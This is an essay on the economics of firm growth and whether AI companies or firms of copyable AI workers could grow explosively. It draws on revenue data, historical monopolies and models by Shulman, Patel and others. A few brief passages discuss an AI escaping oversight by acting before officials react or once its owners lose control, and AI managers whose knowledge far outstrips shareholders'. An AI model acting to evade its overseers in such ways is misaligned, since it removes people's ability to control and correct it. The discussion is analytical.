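A service has network effects if each new user makes it worth more to the others. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network with n users is roughly proportional to n², as is the number of pairs of users. If people joined at a rate proportional to that value, the growth exponent k would be 2, and the number of users would explode.

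Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected in 2006 that most pairs of users never have anything to say to each other. They proposed that a network's value grows as n log n instead, where n is the number of users. By that formula, a network that grows from one billion users to two becomes only about 3% more valuable to each of them. Some networks are also local, so a passenger in Chicago gains nothing when Uber signs up another driver in Paris.

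Companies can also use data from their customers to improve the product. Google records which search results people click, which helps it rank results for the next person. As with averaging independent guesses, halving the error in a prediction usually takes about four times as much data. Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in Amazon's sales forecasts. The longer Amazon had sold a product, the better it could forecast sales, though the gains shrank over time. Having more products in the same category barely helped. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and Amazon has an interest in showing that data give it little advantage, but the result is what statisticians would expect.

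Another advantage of software is that serving one more user costs almost nothing. Suppose a program costs $100 million a year to develop and $1 a year per user to run. With a million users it costs $101 per user, with ten million $11, with a hundred million $2, and with a billion $1.10. The first tenfold increase saves $90 per user and the last saves 90 cents.

AI companies benefit less from this, because every answer takes computing power. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Some of that went to developing new models, but a chatbot is still much more expensive to run than a social network.

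Finally, a company can reinvest its profits in attracting users, collecting data and writing software, but it needs enough projects worth funding and enough experienced managers to run them, which is Penrose's limit again. The chipmaker Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and, for whatever reason, returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders instead of reinvesting it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

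### How long did each doubling take?

The companies' annual reports give their yearly revenue. If we assume steady growth within each year, the doublings took this many years:

| Yearly revenue | Amazon | Google | Facebook | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $2 billion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| $2 to $4 billion | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| $4 to $8 billion | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| $8 to $16 billion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
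| $16 to $32 billion | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| $32 to $64 billion | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| $64 to $128 billion | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| $128 to $256 billion | 2.8 | 3.3 | | |
| $256 to $512 billion | 3.4 | | | |

Growth at Google and Facebook (now Alphabet and Meta) mostly slowed. Each of Google's first four doublings took about 1.26 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to a k of about 0.67. Its doubling time later settled between three and four years.

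Amazon came closer. Between 1999 and 2012 its revenue doubled five times, each time slightly faster than the last, which gives a k of about 1.03. The differences between those doubling times are so small that one recession could have produced them. If the trend had continued, Amazon's revenue would have become infinite after roughly another century, but the next doubling took 3.5 years instead of 2.4.

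Nvidia is the real exception. Its revenue took more than nine years to go from $4 billion to $8 billion, and then the doublings got much faster, mainly because other companies suddenly wanted huge numbers of chips for AI. There may still be a feedback loop, in which better chips allow better AI models, which bring in more money for chips. But it runs through Nvidia's customers and their customers, so it is in the economy rather than in one organization.

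Nvidia's growth has also been uneven since then. Its revenue in the quarter ending in October grew 206% from a year earlier in 2023, 94% in 2024, 62% in 2025 and 103% in 2026, when it reached $115.8 billion. Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter. Growth at that pace would double its revenue in 18 months, though the company often beats its forecasts.

Much of this growth came from hiring. Google's staff grew by almost 90% a year from 2003 to 2006, about twice as fast as the firm in the earlier example, which could double its managers every two years.

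| Company | Staff at first | Revenue per employee | Staff later | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1999 and 2024 | 7,600 | $216,000 | 1,556,000 | $410,000 |
| Google, 2003 and 2024 | 1,628 | $900,000 | 183,323 | $1.9 million |
| Facebook, 2010 and 2024 | 2,127 | $928,000 | 74,067 | $2.2 million |
| Nvidia, years ending January 2016 and 2025 | 9,227 | $543,000 | 36,000 | $3.6 million |

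Amazon became an enormous company between 1999 and 2024, but its revenue per employee stayed about the same after adjusting for the almost 90% rise in American consumer prices. This was partly because it hired so many people to pack and deliver parcels. Google's revenue per employee rose by about a quarter after inflation over 21 years.

### Running out of customers

Even a company with perfect feedback loops can run out of people who might want its product. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve:

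dn/dt = r·n·(1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of users, N is the number of people who could ever become users, and r is the growth rate at the start. While n is small, the last term is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As n approaches N, growth falls towards zero, and the graph looks like a stretched S.

Suppose the number of users doubles every year at first. Going from 1% of the market to 2% takes one year, from 10% to 20% takes 1.2 years, from 20% to 40% takes 1.4 years, and from 40% to 80% takes 2.6 years, after which the number can't double again. We can learn very little from the early part of the curve about how high it will go, because a company with a hundred thousand users grows almost equally fast in a market of a hundred million people or a billion.

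If network effects are strong, the doublings can speed up for a while before the market fills. The user numbers of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, may have grown this way. By OpenAI's count, it had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Those doublings took about ten, six and seven and a half months. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, though that figure may cover more than ChatGPT. If the two latest figures are comparable, users grew 50% in about a year, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The world has a little over eight billion people, so fewer than three doublings are left.

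A company can postpone the slowdown in its growth by starting a new business. Amazon moved from selling books to selling nearly everything else that can be shipped, and then to renting out computers. This is probably why its doubling time stayed so steady for a decade. But each new business has to be larger than the last to add noticeably to growth. A new business that brings in $1 billion a year doubles the size of a company with $1 billion in revenue, but adds only 0.2% to one with $500 billion.

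### Are the AI companies different?

AI companies have grown faster than Google or Facebook did at a similar size. The best measure of this is quarterly revenue, which Anthropic had to publish when it prepared to go public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures from the amended filing. For early 2025, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (The Next Web) reports revenue of $787 million in the second quarter, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $1.16 billion for the first half.

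| Quarter | Revenue (millions) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | about $370 | |
| Second, 2025 | $787 | 2.8 months |
| Third, 2025 | $1,382 | 3.7 months |
| First, 2026 | $4,731 | 3.4 months |
| Second, 2026 | $11,555 | 2.3 months |
| Third, 2026 | $16,956 | 5.4 months |

For about nine months, Anthropic's revenue took less and less time to double, which is what an explosion requires. Then the doublings slowed sharply. Even in the slow quarter, revenue grew by 47%, which was very fast by older standards. Google's revenue grew by 7% in the second quarter of 2004, just before it went public, and Facebook's fell by 6% in the first quarter of 2012, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*.

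Run rates, which extend a short period's revenue to a full year, give a longer record. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so growth was roughly exponential for those three years. According to the investment firm InterCapital, the run rate then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, doubling about every two months. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research company's page of estimates, puts the run rate at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, a pace at which it would take ten months to double.

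Anthropic may not be running out of customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Franzen mentions that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than its suppliers would sell it. In the third quarter, it paid extra to rent some at short notice. A shortage of chips can end sooner than a shortage of people, but a company that depends on other firms' factories can't grow much faster than those firms do for long.

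OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed even more. Its run rate was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put it above $40 billion in August 2026, a doubling about every seven months. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. The *Journal*'s anonymous sources blamed this at least partly on GPT-6.2's poor reception.

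But run rates are not very reliable. In late September, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) put the figure almost $20 billion higher than the *Journal*'s report implies for the same time. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates its run rate, and it had not yet published accounts that would show which figure was right.

Revenue has a ceiling too. Ten more doublings would take Anthropic from $80 billion a year to about $82 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces. At the pace of early 2026, that would have taken less than two years. So either the growth had to slow soon or the world economy had to grow faster than it ever has.

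### Is revenue a kind of ability?

Revenue is a bad measure of ability, which is what grows in an intelligence explosion. The video-call company Zoom more than quadrupled its revenue in the year to January 2021, from $623 million to $2.65 billion, because the pandemic kept people at home, not because its engineers became four times as good at solving problems. Facebook's monthly users doubled between 2012 and 2017 while its revenue rose eightfold, largely because it had learned to sell advertisements on phones. That took some skill, but Facebook was mostly applying the same skill to more people.

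A company's ability can also grow without showing up in its revenue. When Anthropic charges less for a better model, its customers get more for their money, but its sales figures get worse. Google has improved its search engine for over twenty-five years without charging users for it.

The two measures can differ widely in the same company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Revenue still matters to a company whose AI helps with its research, because it pays for the computers. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. A company that earns less than it spends on computing needs investors to grow, but one that earns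 twice what it spends can pay for some of its own growth.

### Superstar firms

Technology seems to have let the leading companies get larger. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen used American census data to measure how much of each industry's sales went to its four largest firms. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share rose from 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from about 15% to 30% in retail. The largest firms' share of employment rose less than their share of sales.

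They argue that the most productive firms now win a larger share of the market because customers can compare prices and switch more easily, and because software and networks favor the firms that are already best. Sales became concentrated fastest in industries where patenting and productivity were also growing fast, which supports this explanation over the idea that big companies had become monopolies that made little effort to improve. But that is a correlation, and weaker antitrust enforcement could also have raised concentration.

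If Autor and his co-authors are right, the ceiling on a firm's size isn't fixed, and a technology better than the internet could raise it again. A higher ceiling would let a company double more times, but it wouldn't make the company double faster. The four largest retailers took thirty years to double their share of the average retail market, and from 30% that share can double only once more.

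## Were organizations held back from inside or from outside?

The leading retailers may have gained market share slowly because large companies are hard to run, or because their competitors fought back. If organizations never exploded because people take years to train and spend their time lobbying the boss, a company might escape that limit by replacing them with AI. But if customers, competitors and governments stopped them, better workers may not be enough.

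Suppose a company's staff can find ways to make it 40% more capable every year, but its sales pay for only a quarter of those improvements, so it becomes only 10% more capable. Replacing the staff with workers who have ten times as many good ideas would not speed this up until the company found more money.

### How outsiders slow a company down

A company's rivals are about as clever as it is. Arbital points out that a corporation faces other corporations of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments and public opinion, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff. These rivals usually have time to respond to a clever move by the company.

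Outsiders can also punish managers personally. In Arbital's example, a company that had a rival's chief executive assassinated would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would bear the legal risk. The agency problem helps outsiders restrain companies in such cases, because managers who cared only about the company would be harder to deter.

Good ideas also spread to other firms. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year. Most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices. The 2% is an average, and the maker of a patented drug may keep far more.

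But a company that invents a better tool can keep using it after everyone else has copied it. Leaks reduce the inventor's profits and its lead over competitors, and they slow self-improvement mainly by leaving less money for the next round of improvements.

Some firms leak very little. The hedge fund manager Renaissance Technologies is secretive, and its Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Yet Medallion has stayed at around $10 billion for years. Its managers pay out the profits instead of reinvesting them, because larger trades would move prices against the fund. The size of the opportunity limited Medallion's growth, much as other companies run out of customers.

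Antitrust law gets stricter as a company gets more dominant, so it could in principle stop an explosion and not just delay one. But American courts rarely go as far as a break-up. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the Bell System was the only monopolist they broke up under the main law against monopolization in the century before 2022. The state can also tax a company, forbid what it does or take it over, and it has an army to back this up. These powers may explain what happened to a few giants, but most companies never get large enough to attract them.

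### Could a fast AI outrun its rivals?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2008 debate about whether such checks would hold back an AI project. Hanson argued that the best competitor's lead is smaller when its information leaks, when shared standards make its designs easier to copy, and when companies share in each other's gains by buying from each other. He thought information had come to leak much more easily over history, and that this was why the first industrial countries displaced others far less completely than the first successful form of life did.

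Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they were made. Two AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in different forms, so an AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in a wide variety of styles and then converge. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

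So far, events have favored Hanson on sharing. Most leading AI models use the same basic design, researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a company can even train its model on the outputs of a competitor's. But copying takes time, and the cost of a delay depends on how fast the leader is improving. If both follow the same exponential path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

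For a rival six months behind, this gives the following leads.

| The leader's ability doubles every | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 |
| Year | 1.4 |
| Month | 64 |
| Week | 67 million |

Shulman (2011) applied this reasoning to states. A government that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might end up many generations of technology ahead. Shulman thought a lead that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let it safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

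The table assumes that copying stays slow while everything else speeds up. If AIs could also copy a competitor's progress in three days, a leader that doubled its ability every week would be ahead by a factor of only about 1.35. AI might speed up copying through espionage and published research, but it probably wouldn't speed up building another data center. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI can do the slowest step in catching up.

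Even if Hanson is right, competitors that keep up with each other could all accelerate at once, and Hanson expected any future jump in growth to be worldwide. Leaks can help explain why no single company pulled far ahead of its industry, but they don't explain why no industry as a whole had runaway growth.

Yudkowsky also thought that many causes of diminishing returns in human economies would not plausibly apply to a single mind. His examples were poor incentives, the difficulty of scaling organizations, regulation, and taxes that rise when things go well. This is convincing for incentives and scaling, but governments could still regulate and tax whoever owns the AI and its computers. The AI would escape this only if it acted before officials could react, or if its owners no longer controlled it.

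### A company with an army

Some organizations faced unusually weak outside checks. If those checks were the main obstacle, these organizations should have sped up.

The English crown gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. The company conquered Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes there. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

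Conquest gave the company a feedback loop, since more land brought in more taxes, which paid for more soldiers. But its first years of power in Bengal nearly ruined it. Its employees made fortunes from private trade and presents from local rulers, while the company spent heavily on its army. After a terrible famine in 1770 and a banking crisis in 1772, it had to ask the British government for a £1.4 million loan. Its directors in London could do little to prevent this, because a letter to India took about six months. These were internal problems, and they appeared just when the company had more freedom than ever.

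The sociologist Emily Erikson argues in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) that the private trade also helped the company, which learned about new ports and markets that captains discovered while trading for themselves.

The company survived the crisis and kept conquering until it controlled most of India, directly or through local rulers, and had little left to conquer. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading in 1834, after which it paid shareholders a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. The crown took over its territory in 1858, after a huge rebellion. So an outside power ended the company, but the company had become a tax collector long before. Its loop also enlarged its resources much more than its ability to solve problems, which makes it a poor test of self-improvement.

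### A monopoly with the best laboratory

AT&T's Bell System is a better test. In 1974 it had about a million employees and more than 80% of the American markets for local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, invented the transistor and the solar cell, and work done there has won nine Nobel Prizes. If brilliant researchers and freedom from competitors were enough to make an organization explode, the Bell System should have come close.

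It neither exploded nor stagnated. Kwoka (1991), in *Productivity and Price Caps in Telecommunications*, reports an estimate that its productivity grew by 3.2% a year between 1948 and 1979, about 2.1 percentage points faster than productivity in the private economy. The estimate accounts for labor, equipment and materials, so the growth doesn't just reflect spending on machines.

Productivity growth even rose somewhat, averaging 2.7% a year from 1948 to 1957, 3.2% over the next ten years, and 3.5% from 1968 to 1979. If we take productivity as the measure of ability, this corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.4. But growth in single years ranged from −1.1% to 5.8%, so the rise could easily be chance. Productivity also doubled only about one and a half times over the whole period, which is too little to tell an explosion from steady growth. And some of the gain may have come from carrying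 more calls over the same network rather than from learning.

The Bell System was also less free than it looks. Regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital, so if it cut costs, it eventually had to cut prices too. A 1956 agreement with the government kept it out of most other businesses, including selling computers. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same agreement made AT&T license its patents free of charge, after which other inventors built more on its work in fields outside telecommunications.

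Some of the limits came from inside. In the 1930s a Bell engineer built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape, but the historian Mark Clark found that managers kept such machines off the market, partly because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues write in *Efficiency and Productivity* that AT&T also lagged badly in developing digital switches for local calls. It was under little pressure to hurry because Bell's local telephone companies still bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982.

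### An economy run as one organization

The Soviet Union went much further than AT&T. From 1928, planners in Moscow tried to run almost the whole economy like a single company. They had no domestic competitors, no antitrust suits and no trouble finding customers, and the army backed them.

Soviet output grew by almost 6% a year in the 1950s but by only about 2% a year in the early 1980s, according to estimates that the economist Gur Ofer reviewed in 1987. The doubling time rose from about 12 years to about 35, whereas in an explosion it would fall.

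Much of the trouble came from inside. A factory manager who beat the plan usually got a higher target the next year, so managers hid what their factories could do. Trying a new method could mean missing this year's target and losing a bonus, and success would usually raise the next target. The planners also lacked the local knowledge that Hayek had written about. Because the state kept bad factories open, better ones didn't replace them.

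The Soviet Union spent a large share of its output on competing with the American military, and Western countries restricted what technology it could buy. Its early growth came partly from moving peasants into factories, which it could do only once. Western economies also slowed in the 1970s. But William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in 1995 that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. A shared slowdown can't explain that, so internal limits probably caused much of the poor growth.

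### What happened after the break-ups

If a very large company's size had been holding it back, its parts should have done better after a break-up. The results differed in the two famous American cases.

Standard Oil had already partly slowed before the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The business historian Alfred Chandler describes how the company reorganized its refineries in the 1880s and cut the cost of refining a gallon of kerosene from about 1.5 cents to 0.5. It couldn't make a saving of that size again. Its share of American refining fell from about 90% around 1880 to about 64% in 1911, largely because competitors had grown up around new oil fields.

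The company held back at least one good idea. William Burton, a chemist who ran a refinery in Indiana, had found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of oil. Daniel Yergin recounts in *The Prize* (1991) that head office refused to pay for the process because it looked dangerous. After the break-up, the newly independent Indiana company put the process into use and was soon earning royalties from other refiners. In this case an outside intervention removed an internal limit.

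AT&T hadn't obviously slowed down before its break-up in 1984. Crandall and colleagues put productivity growth in the American telephone industry at 2.8% a year in the 1960s, 3.9% between 1971 and 1983, and 3.2% between 1984 and 1987. The drop after 1983 may come from changes in how the companies reported their figures, and growth was above 4% after 1985. Crandall calls the data imperfect at best.

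The change is clearer in patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies, or about 1,065 extra. The Bell companies filed about 24% fewer, but produced as many top inventions as before. Research spending in the industry also rose, so companies weren't just patenting more of what they already did.

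Bell's size doesn't seem to have held back its inventiveness, because its successors didn't become more inventive when they became smaller. The extra patents came from other companies. Bell had limited those companies from outside, keeping them out of the market by refusing to connect their equipment or their long-distance calls to its local network.

After the Standard Oil break-up, patents in oil-related technologies rose by about 15% compared with similar fields. Standard Oil had used its control of pipelines and railroad contracts to exclude competitors, and Watzinger and Schnitzer suspect that patenting rose because this exclusion ended. But their records from before 1910 rarely list a patent's owner, so they can't show whether Standard Oil's successor companies became more inventive.

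### Can we tell the two apart?

The cases count against the idea that organizations would explode if outsiders left them alone. The Soviet economy slowed, and the East India Company nearly went bankrupt within a few years of taking over Bengal. But the cases don't show that internal limits alone would prevent an explosion, because all the organizations still faced some outside checks. For example, the Bell System had no serious competitors for most of its history, but regulators controlled its prices.

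A deeper problem with using monopolies as a test is that competitors take away profits but also give managers a reason to improve. *Competition and productivity growth* compares AT&T's long-distance division, which faced growing competition, with eight local telephone monopolies. The long-distance division's efficiency grew markedly faster. Long-distance technology may have been easier to improve, but the result fits what happened with digital switches. An organization without rivals may therefore develop internal problems that rivals would have prevented, and there are few historical examples of organizations that were both free of rivals and under pressure to improve.

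Internal and external limits often worked together. AT&T was slow to adopt digital switches because its managers preferred the switches they already made, and they could delay because their customers had no alternative. At Standard Oil, head office could ignore Burton's idea partly because no competing refiner was using it.

I suspect internal limits are the main reason ordinary companies improve slowly, while very successful ones are held back more by outside limits. Renaissance, for example, ran out of profitable trades rather than cleverness. If so, an AI company that removed its internal limits would soon run into outside ones, and their strength would determine how far it got.

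### Checks on AI companies in 2026

Some of those checks are already visible. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in American towns and counties sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. A company can build somewhere else, so a local ban mostly delays it and raises its expenses, but it will have fewer places to build if enough of them do the same.

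The federal government has asked for less. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Auditors may find problems a company has missed, but these commitments don't limit how fast it can improve its models.

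Anthropic has also slowed itself down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company could drop this internal limit if competitors got too far ahead. The delay applies to only one part of its research, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

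## Why might firms of copyable AI workers escape these limits?

Many of the limits inside an organization exist because its workers are people, who take years to train, forget what they learned, and leave. A company whose workers were all AIs could copy a trained worker for the price of the computing power needed to run the copy. Carl Shulman worked through some of the consequences years before any AI could do a job.

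Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the paper's argument to AI in general.

People work much better at some hours than at others. A company could save an emulation at its best, rested and interested, and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task. When the copy finished, the company would delete it and use the computer for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer tasks, the company could save the emulation again after it had read the background material, and start the copies from there.

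Most people wouldn't agree to exist for only an hour before being deleted, so Shulman expected competition to favor what he called superorganisms, groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of aims they all share. The company could test a saved worker's loyalty in staged situations and then copy that worker as many times as it liked.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), describes a company run entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. The company could copy a team that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. Copies of one AI executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, while a central version collected what the copies learned. Patel cites Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because nobody can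 copy the people in them. Patel is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

He compares such a company to a single mind, but thousands of copies reading different documents are more like a staff whose members think very much alike. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimated that a leading model could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once. Google's employees surely write more than that every day, so the central AI would have to rely on summaries, as a human chief executive does.

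### Which limits does copying remove?

| Limit on human organizations | With copyable workers | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff take years to train | Almost gone | Training the first one and briefing each copy |
| Messages lose meaning between layers | Smaller | No single worker can read everything |
| Employees have private aims | Probably smaller | All the copies may share a wrong aim |
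| Some skills are impossible to write down | Smaller | Combining what different copies have learned |
| Experience fades or leaves with the staff | Almost gone | Saved knowledge still goes out of date |
| Practice makes old methods hard to give up | Smaller | Somebody has to try the new method |
| Good ideas get harder to find | The same | All of it |
| Customers run out | The same | All of it |

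The biggest change is to Penrose's limit. In the earlier example, ten managers took ten years to become 320, because each needed two years to train a newcomer. With copies, adding staff takes only as long as getting the computers to run them. Kwa says AI companies' computing power triples every year. If that is right and each copy needs a fixed amount of computing power, the staff can double every seven and a half months instead of every two years, but the doubling time still doesn't get shorter.

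Hierarchies would also work better. In Williamson's model, a boss whose plans pass through six layers gets 53% of what she intended if each handover preserves 90%. If copies of one model understood each other well enough to preserve 99%, she would get 94%. Patel expects almost no misunderstandings, because AIs could exchange their internal states instead of sentences. But he adds that it may be worth making them use words or something similar, because compressing a thought can turn it into an insight.

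It is harder to judge whether AI firms would escape the problem of workers' private aims. A copy has no career to protect, so it has less reason to lobby the boss or hide bad news, though its training might have taught it to do so anyway. Patel claims the agency problem between a company and its employees would disappear. But he expects it to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

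Copying would also help with competency traps. The factory in the earlier example lost about 7 by switching to a better method, because its workers needed practice. A human company with a thousand such factories would lose about 7,000. A company of copies could have the workers at one factory practice, at a loss of about 7, and then copy them to the other 999. This works only if the factories are similar, and the company would still have to find out which new methods are worth practicing.

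### How large would the firm get?

Imas and colleagues try to answer this with a model that distinguishes two kinds of ability. Competence, L, is how good workers are at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination, y, is how well they work together. In the paper's main example, a firm with m workers has

output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(y−1)

The middle part is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly at first and then levels off at about 5.75. The last part combines what workers gain by building on each other's work with what they lose by having to pay attention to more colleagues. If y is below 1, the losses are larger, and they keep growing with the firm. Output per worker is therefore highest at a certain size, which we can find by setting the growth rate of the expression to zero:

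m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

L multiplies output by the same factor at every firm size, so it doesn't change which size is best. Making every worker twice as competent doubles the firm's output but leaves its best size the same.

| Coordination (y) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

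From the first row to the last, the firm becomes 29 times as large, but output per worker only about doubles. Once y is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. But at y = 1.05, doubling an already large firm raises output per worker by only 3.5%.

A small advantage is enough to concentrate an industry if the market is large. Imas and colleagues prove, for a more general version of the model, that when AI coordination is below the threshold, a growing market gains more firms, each with a shrinking share. Above the threshold, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market. In a small market, the largest firm runs out of customers before its size gives it much of an advantage, so smaller firms can survive.

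The best sizes follow from the formula by algebra, but the formula, the number 1.75 and the treatment of coordination as a single number are all assumptions. The model doesn't imply that AI will cross the threshold, and the early measurements that Imas and colleagues cite put teams of AI agents well below it. The sizes in the table are also much too small for real companies. Walmart's 2.1 million employees would be the best number only if y were above 0.999999. So the model is more useful for distinguishing competence from coordination than for predicting the size of any firm.

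It also contains a feedback loop. Raising y by 0.01 increases output by about 2% in a firm of six and about 15% in a firm of a million. If AIs coordinate better than people, a firm has more reason to replace its people with AIs as it grows. Replacing them raises the firm's average coordination, which makes a still larger firm worthwhile. The loop ends when the firm has no people left to replace.

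Beyond the threshold, better coordination can make the dominant firm smaller again. Suppose the whole market buys 10,000 units and L is 1. One firm needs about 1,220 copies to supply the market at y = 1.05, but only about 500 at y = 1.2, because it uses them better.

### Sending local knowledge to the center

AI may also make it easier for a head office to run operations directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns much of the local knowledge Hayek wrote about into data a company can store and copy, including habits that experienced workers can't explain but that show up in their recorded work. Well before modern AI, in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples.

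Having the information isn't enough if nobody at head office has time to use it, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include a limit on that too. Suppose a chain has N cafés and head office can process information from only K of them. Where it does, running the cafés jointly makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable. If she fell out with the chain and kept her café, her effort would still be worth a fraction α of its usual value. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

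λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the condition for central ownership to win requires λ to be above 2.5 if head office can keep up with five cafés. If AI lets it keep up with all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough. Central ownership may also win at lower values, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

The argument is weaker for rare situations, where there is little data to learn from, and for decisions that can't wait for an answer from far away. AI can also send head office's knowledge to the cafés, which would let them manage more on their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect firms to be larger and local managers to have less independence, mainly because only the center can account for how the cafés affect one another.

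### Or would firms shrink?

Coase's theory also allows the opposite prediction. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could make it very cheap to find suppliers, haggle with them and check that they deliver, and expect big shifts in what companies make and what they buy.

The firm in the earlier example organized 17 services itself, because the 17th cost as much to organize inside as to buy. If AI halves the cost of dealing with outsiders, the firm will keep only seven. If AI instead halves the cost of organizing work inside, the firm will expand to 37. If it halves both, the firm will stay at 17. So AI's effect on firm size depends on which cost falls more. Shahidi and colleagues don't cover AI's effect on the cost of production.

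In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that whether AI makes firms larger depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. They expect larger firms in logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge lasts. In law, medicine and software, where it goes out of date quickly, they expect companies to buy most of their work from small, specialized providers. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep an AI tax adviser up to date. A specialist with 200 clients can cover that by charging each one $5,000, while a company with its own adviser pays the full million.

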